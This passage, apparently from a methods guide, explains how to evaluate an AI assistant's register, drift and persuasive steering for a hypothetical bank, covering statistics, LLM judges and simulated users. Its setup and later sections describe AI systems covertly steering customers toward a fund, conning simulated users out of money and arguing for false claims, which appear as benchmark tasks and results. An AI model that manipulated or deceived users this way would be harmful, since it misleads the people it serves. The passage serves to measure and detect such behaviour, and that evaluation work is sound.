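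The benchmark also shows why the bank should test the assistant with its full instructions. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long instructions that ChatGPT used at the time, its English was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own English under short instructions.

### Comparing whole distributions

Averages can hide errors that cancel out. If half of the assistant's replies are too stiff and half too chatty, their average position may be exactly right. Nieth and colleagues avoid this by comparing the whole spread of feature profiles, using a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy*. It starts from a similarity between two texts, which is 1 if their profiles are identical and approaches 0 as they differ. Then:

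distance² = *HH* + *MM* − 2 × *HM*

*HH* is the average similarity between human texts, *MM* the average between the model's texts, and *HM* the average between a human text and a model text. If the model's texts had the same distribution as the human texts, the three averages would be equal and the distance would be 0. With invented values of *HH* = 0.50, *MM* = 0.60 and *HM* = 0.45, the squared distance is 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20.

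To learn what counts as a large distance, the researchers repeatedly drew two separate groups of 600 human texts from the same register and compared them. The squared distance between such groups was almost always below about 0.0025. Every model's squared distance from human texts exceeded this in all five registers. Relative to this baseline, the models did much worse at spoken conversation than at how-to articles.

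The ranking of the models also depended on the register. The fairly small Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, while the larger Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. A bank therefore cannot use a general ranking to choose a model for the register it needs. Rewording the instructions changed the distances but not the order of the models, though the researchers checked this only for conversation.

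This design is closer to the bank's case than the Czech and English benchmark is, because the models received a description of the situation instead of a text to continue. As Nieth and colleagues point out, a model that continues a text can copy that text's register.

The distance requires hundreds of texts, and it doesn't show in which direction the model is wrong, so the evaluators still have to look at the dimensions. It also covers only the features on the list, so a reply can have a perfectly human profile and still be confusing or false.

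### Classifiers and authorship embeddings

Evaluators train a *classifier* on labelled texts in the target register and in other registers, so that it can estimate the probability that a new text belongs to the target. It can score a single reply, but it may rely on a shortcut. If the plain texts in its training data are also the shortest, it may label texts as plain because they are short. It can also mislabel texts in registers that were missing from its training data. For example, a classifier trained only on plain chats and legal contracts will probably label a sarcastic reply as plain chat.

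Evaluators can catch some of these faults by testing the classifier on new human texts first. Wang and colleagues did this with their programs for recognising authors, and the type that judges whether the same person wrote two texts was right 88–91% of the time.

An *authorship embedding* turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that gives the text a position in a space with many dimensions. Training moves texts by the same writer closer together and texts by different writers further apart. The similarity of two texts depends on the angle between their vectors and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

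This instrument suits a company that wants its assistant to sound like a particular person. It is less suited to measuring register, because its training emphasises differences between writers, and a register is something writers share. If it is used anyway, the bank needs reference points from its own texts.

### Giving a score a floor and a ceiling

Suppose the assistant's replies have an average similarity of 0.70 to the advisers' chats. The number means little until the evaluators know what other texts would score. The *ceiling* is the score of the held-back chats, here 0.76. The *floor* is the score of human texts from outside the register, such as the bank's formal letters, here 0.62. The scaled score is:

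(score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor) = (0.70 − 0.62) ÷ (0.76 − 0.62) = 0.57

The assistant is 57% of the way from the formal letters to the advisers' chats. Its replies could all be slightly off, or some could be perfect and others far off, so 57% isn't the share of replies in the right register.

The score depends on which texts set the floor. If legal contracts scored 0.50 and the bank used them instead of letters, the same assistant would get 0.20 ÷ 0.26 = 0.77. Evaluators should describe the floor texts alongside the result and check that the floor and ceiling are far apart, because dividing by a small gap turns tiny differences into large scores.

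### Four scores for the same texts

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) tested how well models imitate individual bloggers. It concerns personal style, not register, but it shows how much results can depend on the measure used. An open model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote five posts for each of 50 bloggers by each of four methods, 1,000 texts in all. One method gave the model only a neutral summary of the topic. The other three added either examples of the blogger's writing, a written profile of the blogger's style, or examples combined with measurements and contrasting posts by other people.

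Sawant's companion paper, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), adds a floor and a ceiling for a count of 60 common function words, such as "the" and "of". In both papers, the floor is the score of posts by different bloggers, and the ceiling is the score of the blogger's own other posts. The table applies the formula above to the texts the model wrote from a style profile.

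| Instrument | Floor | Ceiling | Generated texts | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship embeddings | 0.626 | 0.756 | 0.502 | −0.95 |
| Function words | 0.695 | 0.742 | 0.761 | 1.40 |
| LLM judge: share of the blogger's traits present | 0.390 | 0.427 | 0.542 | 4.11 |
| LLM judge: same author plausible | 7% | 30% | 29% | 0.96 |

By embedding similarity, the imitations were less like the blogger's writing than a random stranger's posts were. All four methods scored between 0.484 and 0.508, well below the floor. The generated posts were much more similar to each other than to human posts, so Sawant concludes that the model has a strong style of its own, which instructions modify but don't remove. Part of the gap may instead arise because the bloggers wrote spontaneously while the model wrote from summaries, and because the embeddings' training data included no model-written text.

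The function-word count suggests the opposite, but its floor and ceiling are only 0.047 apart. Texts the model wrote knowing nothing about the blogger also scored 0.741, almost exactly the ceiling, so a high score is not evidence of imitation. The bank can guard against this by using the same assistant's score without register instructions as another reference point.

Across the 1,000 texts, the correlation was 0.026 between embeddings and function words, 0.013 between embeddings and the judge's trait score, and 0.067 between function words and the trait score. A text's score on one instrument therefore barely predicted its score on another.

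Noise explains some of this weak correlation, because single blog posts are short and the judge's lists of traits were unreliable. All the texts also came from one model, which leaves less variation to measure. The correlation would probably be stronger across a mix of contracts, chats and poems. Even so, two reasonably reliable measures of the same quality should correlate far more strongly than this.

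Wang and colleagues also found that two measures disagreed about whether models imitate journalists or bloggers better. On a subset of their texts, averaged over three models, the same-author program accepted 96% of the imitations of journalists but only 19% of the imitations of bloggers. A comparison of measured style features matched 60% of the journalist imitations to the right writer and 83% of the blogger imitations.

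A single "style fidelity" score is therefore hard to interpret, and averaging the instruments doesn't help much. The average of three uncorrelated scores correlates at only about 0.58 with each, so it shares a third of its variation with each and measures none of them well. The bank would do better to choose one main instrument before the test, based on evidence that it separates held-back chats from texts in other registers, and to report the others beside it.

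### LLM judges

An LLM judge can score a reply's register against a description. It is cheap, handles short texts and can explain its scores. Sawant's judge read ten of a blogger's posts, wrote five yes-or-no questions about the blogger's style, and answered them for each generated text. In a separate step, it compared the text with a real post and decided whether the same person could have written both. Sawant separated the steps because asking everything at once changed the judge's answers to the style questions.

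The trait scores have two serious faults. First, the judge's questions were inconsistent. When it wrote them again for the same blogger, the lists had an average overlap of only 0.22, where 1 would mean identical lists. Second, the scores were circular, because the judge writes its questions the same way a model writes a style profile, by reading the blogger's posts and listing their striking features. Texts that follow the profile therefore do well on the questions, and they scored higher than the blogger's own posts.

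The bank could create the same circularity by giving its style guide to both the assistant and the judge. If the guide recommends sentences under 15 words, the assistant will write them and the judge will score them highly. Those scores fairly measure whether the assistant follows the guide, but not whether customers find its writing plain. To detect the problem, the evaluators can also have the judge score the advisers' held-back chats. If the assistant scores far higher than the advisers, the judge's scores probably reflect adherence to the guide.

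Prompts can distort a judge's scores too. When Sawant used the first sentence of a real post as the prompt, the judge accepted 50% of the texts as the blogger's own, even though the model had no other information about the blogger. When the prompts were neutral summaries instead, the judge accepted 22%.

### Human raters

The bank cares about how its customers read the replies, so it also needs human raters. They should be new to the project, for the same reasons as other held-out users, and should not know which version produced each reply. One good method is to show a rater an adviser's reply and the assistant's reply to the same question and ask which is plainer. If raters choose the assistant's reply about half the time, the assistant writes about as plainly as the advisers.

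Raters need a narrow question, because general impressions can differ from what is in the text. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 80 people aged 65 or over talk to a health assistant that received information about each of them. On average, participants rated it nearly 4 out of 5 for adapting to them, but its replies were only slightly closer in meaning to a participant's own information than to other participants' information.

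Research on register and style most lacks human ratings. Wang and colleagues ran no large human evaluation, and Sawant did not check the judge against people's judgments. Nieth and colleagues plausibly expect readers to find text unnatural if it misses a register's patterns, but their experiments compare texts and do not measure readers' reactions. It is therefore unclear how far a model's text can differ from the human sample before an ordinary customer notices.

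### Scoring a conversation turn by turn

An average over a whole conversation can hide a decline. If the assistant's scaled score falls steadily from 0.74 in the first reply to 0.40 in the tenth, the average is 0.57, the same as for an assistant that scores 0.57 throughout. The evaluators should score each reply, average the scores for each turn across conversations, and plot the averages against the turn number.

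Evaluators should compare the assistant's tenth reply with human advisers' tenth replies, because people also write differently at the end of a chat. Evaluators should also plot the same conversations at every turn, because the average can change just because the more formal customers leave early.

A plot for all users can still hide the worst cases, so the bank should also report how many conversations remain above an agreed minimum score at each turn. This shows how long the assistant keeps its register.

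### Drift and sensible adaptation

*Drift* here means that a model gradually leaves its assigned register when the user hasn't asked it to and the operator doesn't want it to. If a customer writes "I don't understand, can you say that more simply?", a simpler reply is what the customer asked for, so it doesn't count as drift.

*CONVODRIFT* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" differently, labelling a turn as drift when the user asks for a change of style, such as a more casual tone. The dataset contains 15,727 conversations in which a model wrote both sides. In each one, the user asks for a short text, such as an email or a tweet, and then requests five changes. The data therefore show adaptation on request. Consecutive replies overlapped less in wording after requests for a change of style (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1) than after other requests (0.61). A test that penalised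 every change of wording would lower the model's score for doing what the user asked.

The bank has to decide before the test which adaptations to permit. It might allow simpler words and shorter answers on request but no jokes or slang, even if the customer uses them. Coders can then mark each turn where a customer asks for a change, and evaluators can score those turns separately.

### Whether drift keeps growing

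Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its instructions levels off rather than growing with every turn. In the part of their study closest to register, models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Later messages asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The original instructions were mandatory, so a model that gave in to these requests was breaking them.

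At each turn, the researchers measured how differently the tested model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, rated the possible next words. This divergence went up and down without growing steadily. They then fitted a line:

change by the next turn = *a* + *b* × current divergence

When *b* is negative, high divergence tends to fall, and no change is expected when divergence equals −*a* ÷ *b*. For the smaller of two Llama models, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so this level was about 20.4.

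Regression to the mean would also produce the negative *b* that Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force pulling the model back. For pure noise around a fixed level, *b* is about −1, and the larger Llama model had −1.05. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that divergence didn't grow uncontrollably within eight turns, but weak evidence that anything was correcting it.

The researchers also tested whether repeating the original instructions reduces drift, and report that it consistently did. But their estimates for the rewriting task are mixed. With reminders, the level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. In a second task, the models played customers of a shop or an airline, and reminders reduced the average divergence of all three models by 6–12%. However, that task measured whether the models stuck to the customer's goal,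 not whether they kept a register.

A model's register can stay constant and still be wrong, as when an assistant becomes too casual by the third turn and then stops drifting. The reference model, GPT-4.1, can also be a poor target, because a model that differs from it may be closer to what the bank wants.

### Why real users matter

Neither *Drift No More?* nor ConvoDrift used conversations with real users. This is a serious limitation for measuring register, because a customer's language can influence the assistant's. A language model continues the text it is given, which after ten turns includes everything the customer has typed. The best models in the Czech and English benchmark could continue 500 words of someone's writing in a very similar style.

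Real customers write in many different ways, which can pull an assistant out of its assigned register. Some write "hiya is this fund any good lol", others write like solicitors, and others are angry or are writing in their second language. A language model playing a customer may be less varied and more formal. When Nieth and colleagues had models write spoken conversation, all of them produced less involved (less personal and interactive) language than people do. If simulated customers write like this, they will barely test whether the assistant keeps its register when a customer writes in a different one.

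The evaluators can directly measure how the customer's register affects the assistant's. They take a real conversation at, say, the fifth turn and write a formal and a casual version of the customer's next message, with the same content. They give each version to a separate copy of the assistant and compare the replies. Everything else is identical, so any consistent difference across many pairs must come from the wording. Correlating customers' language with the assistant's would be less informative, because the assistant also influences how customers write.

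### Checking the judge on drift

Scoring every turn of 1,200 conversations by hand would take too long, so the bank will probably use an LLM judge. Whether that works depends on what the judge has to recognise. In ConvoDrift, Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with the majority of three human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for whether the user had asked for a style change and 0.93 for its direction (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The task was fairly easy because users stated their requests openly. The annotators were also correcting existing labels, which may have made them agree more than if they had labelled from scratch.

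Unrequested departures are harder to recognise. In Viranda and colleagues' study of care for older adults, the assistant was supposed to follow a plan for each session, such as asking about a person's mood without giving advice. GPT-5.4-mini, acting as judge, labelled 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns (10.5%) as drift from that plan, across 449 sessions with the 80 participants. The study doesn't measure register, but the judge's task was similar.

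To check these labels, the researchers had people annotate 12 other sessions without seeing the model's answers. The people marked 30 turns as drift. The model had marked only 15 of those turns, and no others.

Doubling the 10.5% would not be justified, because in another set of 36 sessions the model's annotations showed slightly more drift than the human's. The two also agreed only weakly about which sessions had the most drift. Viranda and colleagues therefore treat their drift results as exploratory. The model was more reliable at checking whether the assistant had covered the required parts of a session, perhaps because it had a list of things to look for.

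The bank should run the same kind of check on its own conversations, with human labels for early and late turns of both versions. The judge's error rate has to be similar for the two versions, or the comparison will be wrong. Suppose the judge flags 8% of the neutral version's replies and 12% of the steering version's, and every flag is correct. If it catches half of the departures from the register in both, the true rates are 16% and 24%. If it catches half in the neutral version but three-quarters in the steering version, both true rates are 16%, and steering has not affected the register.

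## How many users, topics and conversations are needed

The bank's 6-point effect is an estimate from 1,200 people, and a different 1,200 would have produced a somewhat different number. The *standard error* is the typical size of such chance differences. A *95% confidence interval* is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. Intervals calculated this way would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Adding users narrows the interval. Adding conversations with the same users narrows it much less, and testing only a few topics limits how narrow it can become.

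### Conversations and replies from the same person

Suppose a cheaper test recruits 100 people and has each of them hold ten conversations with one version of the assistant. This produces 1,000 ratings, but they are not independent. Someone who distrusts banks will probably rate the fund low all ten times, so the tenth rating adds little to the first nine. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

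The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of conversations per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If 100 people have 10 conversations each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 conversations then give about as much information as 1,000 ÷ 3.7, or about 270, conversations with different people. Ignoring the repetition makes the standard error too small by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9.

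The correlation is hard to know in advance. The pilot for *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in chatbots' conversation, estimated it at only 0.011. At that value, ten conversations per person would waste less than a tenth of the data. But *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations in which pilots were usually too small to estimate this correlation precisely, so it is safer to plan with a higher value than the pilot's. *A Cracked Mirror* was similarly cautious about how widely ratings vary, using the larger of two estimates from the pilot. It simulated 2,000 studies at each sample size it considered and chose 1,060 participants, the smallest number it tried that was precise enough in 95% of the simulations.

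The loss is smaller when each person rates everything being compared. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports 29,140 ratings from 47 people, who each rated ten models' answers to 62 questions. A harsh rater was harsh to all ten models, so harshness cancels out when the models are compared. However, the raters were volunteers from professional networks, and adding questions would not show whether other people prefer the same models.

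Replies within a conversation also resemble one another. If the bank scores the register of ten replies to each of 600 users and the scores correlate at 0.4, the 6,000 scores carry about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. This is only an approximation, because neighbouring replies are usually more alike than distant ones. A *cluster bootstrap* doesn't need a single correlation. It draws 600 users at random from the original 600, allowing repeats and keeping each user's replies together, and recalculates the average score. After thousands of draws, the spread of the averages gives the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrased questions the same way, resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. The method works well with hundreds of users, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*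 warns that it understates the uncertainty when there are few clusters.

### Topics are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised what he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". An experimenter might show people a few dozen words and conclude that they read one kind of word faster than another. The usual statistics allowed for the chance that other people would respond differently, but not that other words would give a different result. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) extends the argument to any experiment in which people respond to a sample of things, such as faces or therapists. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson) reports simulations of tests that allowed for variation in only people or only words. In extreme cases the rate of false positives was at least ten times what it should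 have been, which would raise a 5% rate to at least 50%.

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational and psychological tests, applies the same reasoning to every feature of a test that could have been different, including the questions, the examiners and the day. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the variation in scores, then calculates how many questions or examiners a future test needs. An LLM judge is one such feature, and if the bank scores register with one judge and one prompt, more conversations will not reduce the error from that choice, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out.

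At the bank, the topics are customers' questions, such as how to save for a house deposit or what to do with an inheritance. Steering may work well on one and badly on another. In a *crossed design*, every user discusses every topic, so the results form a grid with a row for each user and a column for each topic. Each row belongs to one version of the assistant, while each column contains ratings from both. The formula that Judd and colleagues give for this design has three parts:

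- differences between users, divided by the number of users
- differences between topics in the size of the effect, divided by the number of topics
- leftover noise, divided by the number of ratings

Discussing twelve questions would exhaust the bank's users, so each user discusses just one. The first and third parts then merge:

variance of the average effect = 2σ² ÷ *n* + τ² ÷ *k*

Here *n* is the number of users in each group, σ the standard deviation of their ratings after adjusting for the baseline, *k* the number of topics, and τ (tau) the standard deviation of the true effect across topics. The standard error is the square root of the total.

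### The bank's margin of error

Suppose the bank's baseline and final ratings correlate at 0.6. Adjusting for the baseline reduces the standard deviation from 20 points to 16. With 600 users per group, the user part of the variance is 2 × 16² ÷ 600 = 0.85, and the standard error is √0.85 = 0.92. The interval is 6 ± 1.8 points.

This interval is correct if the bank cares only about the questions it tested. To draw a conclusion about customers' financial questions in general, it has to add the topic part. If it tested 12 questions and the effect varies across them with a standard deviation of 4 points, that part is 4² ÷ 12 = 1.33. The standard error rises to √(0.85 + 1.33) = 1.48, and the interval widens to about 6 ± 2.9.

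Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because 12 topics give only a rough estimate of how much the effect varies. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by 2.20 instead of 1.96, which gives about 6 ± 3.3. The table omits this correction to keep the designs comparable.

| Users per group | Topics | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12, conclusions about these only | 0.92 | 6 ± 1.8 |
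| 600 | 12 | 1.48 | 6 ± 2.9 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 1.19 | 6 ± 2.3 |
| 600 | 24 | 1.23 | 6 ± 2.4 |
| 600 | 100 | 1.01 | 6 ± 2.0 |

Doubling the number of topics helps almost as much as recruiting ten times as many users, and costs far less. With 12 topics, the standard error cannot fall below 1.15, however many users take part. Researchers often overlook this limit. Judd and colleagues cite a review of research on how well people detect lies, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people or statements for them to judge.

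The calculation also assumes that the topics are a fair sample. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, propose choosing topics much as researchers choose participants. The bank could draw topics at random from last year's customer questions, because a hand-picked list might favour questions on which the fund is easy to recommend. A team repeating the study should draw new topics as well as new users, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends, because the first result may have depended on the original topics.

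The political experiments show how much results can vary by topic. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 argue that immigrants without legal status should pay lower tuition fees, support rose by 31.4 percentage points. When it argued against lower fees to people who had supported them, opinion moved by 7.1 points. On the minimum wage, the two figures were 20.1 and 16.2. The researchers had planned to average the four results as if they measured a single effect, which by a rough calculation would have given a standard error of about 1.1 points. They instead used a method that lets the effect vary, which gave a standard error of 5.1 points. The *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 707 issues, so variation between issues would add very little to the uncertainty of its overall average.

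### Comparing two models

*Power* is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

users, where δ (delta) is the difference the evaluators want to detect. Halving δ quadruples *n*.

The *Levers* study suggests how large the differences between models might be. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 10.5 and Grok-3 9.1. With the bank's standard deviation of 16, detecting a gap of 2.7 points, like the one between GPT-4o and Grok-3, takes about 550 users per model, and detecting a gap of 1.25 points takes about 2,570.

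These figures are for a direct comparison between the steered versions of two models. To separate the effect of steering from that of ordinary answers, the bank also needs a neutral version of each model. That makes four groups instead of two, and each has to be twice as large, so the total for a 1.25-point gap rises from about 5,100 users to about 20,600.

Both models should discuss the same topics, so that a topic on which people are easy to persuade raises both scores. In the four comparisons by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 by 12.3, 2.2, 6.0 and 6.8 points. The average lead is 6.8 points with a standard error of about 2.1, so the lead is known much more precisely than Claude's own effect. With only four comparisons, though, the interval for the lead still runs from roughly 0 to 13 points.

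The number of topics also limits how small a gap the study can detect. If the gap between two models varies across topics with a standard deviation of 2 points, 12 topics cannot give 80% power to detect an average gap of 1.25 points, even with unlimited users. Reaching that power would take more than 20 topics.

### Rare reports of steering

Comparing two percentages takes a different formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected shares:

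*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

About 220 users per group are enough to detect the difference between the bank's hit rate of 22% and its false alarm rate of 12%. With 600 per group, the sensitivity of 0.40 has an interval from about 0.23 to 0.57, so users evidently noticed something, but the estimate of how much is still rough.

Open questions produce fewer reports. If 4% of steered users and 2% of neutral users mention a push in their own words, the formula gives about 1,140 users per group, and a study with 600 per group would miss the difference almost half the time. Even if none of 600 users reports a problem, the true rate could be as high as about 0.5%, or one user in 200.

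These formulas assume one answer per person. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) used a similar calculation to estimate that detecting a difference between 50% and 57% would require 796 observations per condition. The researchers called the result approximate because their data contained repeated measurements.

### Subgroups

A study large enough to estimate the average effect may be far too small to estimate the effect on the people who matter most. If customers over 75 make up 5% of the bank's users, each group contains about 30 of them, and the interval for the effect on them is ±8 points. Narrowing it to ±3 requires about 220 per group. Ordinary recruitment would need about 8,800 people to find that many, so the bank should recruit older customers deliberately and reduce their weight when it calculates the overall average.

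Showing that two subgroups differ is harder than measuring either one. The standard error of a difference between two equal halves is twice that of the overall effect, here 1.85 instead of 0.92. In the earlier example, steering raised ratings by 3 points among customers the fund suits and by 9 among the rest. The bank's study would detect this 6-point difference about 90% of the time, but a 3-point difference only about 37% of the time.

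Readers of a null result need to know how small an effect the study could have detected. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 people on whether chatbots shift users' values, reports beside every null result the smallest effect it had 80% power to detect, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For the bank, that effect is 2.6 points on the 12 questions tested and at least 4.1 points on financial questions in general.

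### People who leave

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can become different if people leave for different reasons. Suppose 5% of steered users and 1% of neutral users quit before the final rating, and in both groups those who quit would have rated the fund 20 points lower than those who stayed. Their absence raises the steered average by 1 point and the neutral average by 0.2, so the bank overstates the effect by 0.8 points.

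Chatting with a persuasive AI does seem to make some participants drop out. In the first survey by Chen and colleagues, final answers were missing for 0.25% of the placebo group and 1.4–2.0% of those who talked to a chatbot. Losses this small could change the results by only about two percentage points, even if everyone who left had resisted persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 1.7–3.5% of participants after assignment, with some evidence that the losses differed between conditions. When they replaced each missing final rating with the same person's baseline rating, their main results held.

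That replacement assumes that the people who left had not changed their minds. It overstates the effect if they left because the push annoyed them and turned them against the fund. The bank can add a worst case by giving every missing steered user a rating of 0 and every missing neutral user a rating of 100. With averages of 58 and 52 among those who stayed, the effect falls from 6 points to 2.6, so dropout alone could not have produced the effect. If 20% of the steered users had left, the worst-case effect would have been negative.

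### Many comparisons and a plan made in advance

The bank has several outcomes, many possible subgroups and perhaps several models. If no real effects exist, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Comparing every pair of seven models takes 21 comparisons.

Two corrections are common. *Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest of *k* p-values with 0.05 ÷ *k*, the next with 0.05 ÷ (*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If three tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Holm's method, but all three are under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits results that the bank will base a decision on, and Benjamini–Hochberg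 is better for finding patterns to test again. Either works only if it includes every test that the evaluators ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies the correction to all pairs, including any that a user might prefer not to report.

*Preregistration* means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. The bank's plan should specify one main outcome, the number of users and topics, the method for choosing topics, the rules for excluding people and handling missing answers, and the LLM judge and its prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites a study in which someone choosing models and prompts in bad faith could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects.

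Researchers can still make changes after setting a plan. Chen and colleagues disclosed that they had changed their averaging method and reported that their findings held under both methods, so readers can judge the change for themselves.

### What an average hides

The bank's average effect of 6 points could arise because steering moved every customer by 6 points, or because it moved one in ten by 60 and left the rest alone, which would be much more worrying. An experiment in which each person uses only one version cannot fully distinguish these cases, because nobody observes how a steered customer would have rated the fund after a neutral conversation. Judd and colleagues explain that this design mixes variation in the effect between people with ordinary differences between them and with noise. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the conversation does not solve this, because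 the rating might have changed just as much with the neutral version.

The data do put limits on how many people steering could have won over. Suppose that 30% of steered users and 24% of neutral users put their bonus into the fund. Steering must have won over at least 6% of people, and could have won over as many as 30% if it also put off the 24% who would otherwise have invested. The spread of ratings can also help distinguish a large effect on a few users from a small effect on many. If steering moved a random tenth of users by 60 points, the standard deviation in the steered group would rise from 16 to about 24, which the evaluators would easily notice. If it moved a random half by 12 points, the standard deviation would rise only to about 17, and a study of this size would often miss the change.

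To measure the effect on each person properly, the bank would have to observe the same people several times with each version. This is reasonable for judging register, because reading one reply hardly changes how plain the next one seems. It works badly for persuasion and detection, because a customer who has already heard the case for the fund may start the next conversation persuaded or suspicious.

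## When simulated users and automated judges can replace people

Recruiting 1,200 people every time the bank rewords its assistant's instructions would be slow and expensive. A *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part of a customer, is much cheaper and available at any hour. Simulated users can already do some of the work that comes before a test on people, but they are not yet reliable enough to supply the final numbers, because their stated views often change at different rates from people's and in response to different things.

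### How an automated persuasion test works

Evaluators give the model under test a goal, such as winning support for a policy. The model argues, the simulated user answers, and the evaluators score the conversation. The score can come from a rule (whether the user handed over money), a self-report (the user's rating before and after the conversation), or an LLM judge that rates how persuasive the model was.

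Simulated users make it easy to repeat a test. The bank could send the same simulated customer, with the same savings and worries, to twenty versions of the assistant, whereas a real customer would remember the earlier conversations. The bank could then drop the versions that invent fees or ignore questions before any person uses them. Evaluators can also try scenarios that no ethics board would allow with people, such as an assistant urging someone in debt to borrow money and invest it. In all these uses, evaluators can get much of their evidence from what the assistant writes, without trusting the simulated customer's reaction.

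### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

In the comparison of nine automated tests described earlier, Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for every simulated user and GPT-4o as the judge wherever a test needed one. The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of the fifteen models matched a ranking by general capability.

| Test | What the model has to do | Where the score comes from | Correlation with capability |
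|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Self-report | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify the choice of one argument over another | LLM judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Self-report | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Program trained on people's judgements | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Trick the user into saying a secret word | Rule and LLM judge | 0.58 |
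| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant user into something harmless | LLM judge | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con the user out of money | Rule | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the user of a false fact | Rule | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a debate | Rule | Not calculated |

The tests use different scales, so the researchers compared positions instead of scores. The usual measure is Spearman's *rank correlation*:

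rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's positions on the two tests. Suppose five models place 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 on another. The squared differences add up to 16, and the correlation is 1 − 96 ÷ 120 = 0.2. The correlation between real pairs of tests averaged 0.25, so their agreement was typically about as weak as in this example.

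Noise is unlikely to explain such disagreement, because eight of the nine tests were internally consistent. Their *split-half reliability*, the correlation between the models' scores on two random halves of a test (corrected for the extra noise in half a test), was between 0.82 and 0.99. The ninth, Mislead Debate, reached only 0.74, partly because a length limit cut messages short, so the main analysis omits it.

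Reliability also shows how much noise could have lowered the agreement. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without noise. If both reliabilities are 0.9, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.28. Using cautious estimates of reliability, Dementaviciute and colleagues got an average corrected correlation of 0.29, far below the 0.7 that researchers commonly expect from two measures of the same thing. Split-half reliability cannot reveal a consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, because the bias affects both halves equally.

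The limited agreement between tests came mostly from the weaker models, which most tests ranked near the bottom. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 (interval −0.16 to 0.19) among the five frontier models, which included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five models is a small sample, and a simulated user that gives in easily may hide differences between strong persuaders. Still, safety rules mainly concern models like these five, and their ranking on one test did not predict their ranking on another.

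### Willingness and ability

Since refusals count as zero, a model's score on these tests is roughly:

score = share of tasks it attempts × share of attempts that succeed

The False Claim test shows how much the first factor matters. The model writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question, using a strategy such as an appeal to authority. The simulated user reads the paragraph and answers the question. With 120 questions and eleven strategies, each model writes 1,320 paragraphs.

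GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it supported the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across all models. By the formula, its score would be about 0.36 × 0.91 = 0.33. A model that supported the claim in 88% of its paragraphs and succeeded at the median rate would score 0.55 and appear much more persuasive.

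Models declined to support the claim, either openly or by correcting it, in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs, and models that declined more often tended to have lower test scores (correlation −0.81). Counting only the paragraphs that supported the claim raised the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. The score from those paragraphs still doesn't measure ability alone, since a cautious model may have supported only the more believable claims.

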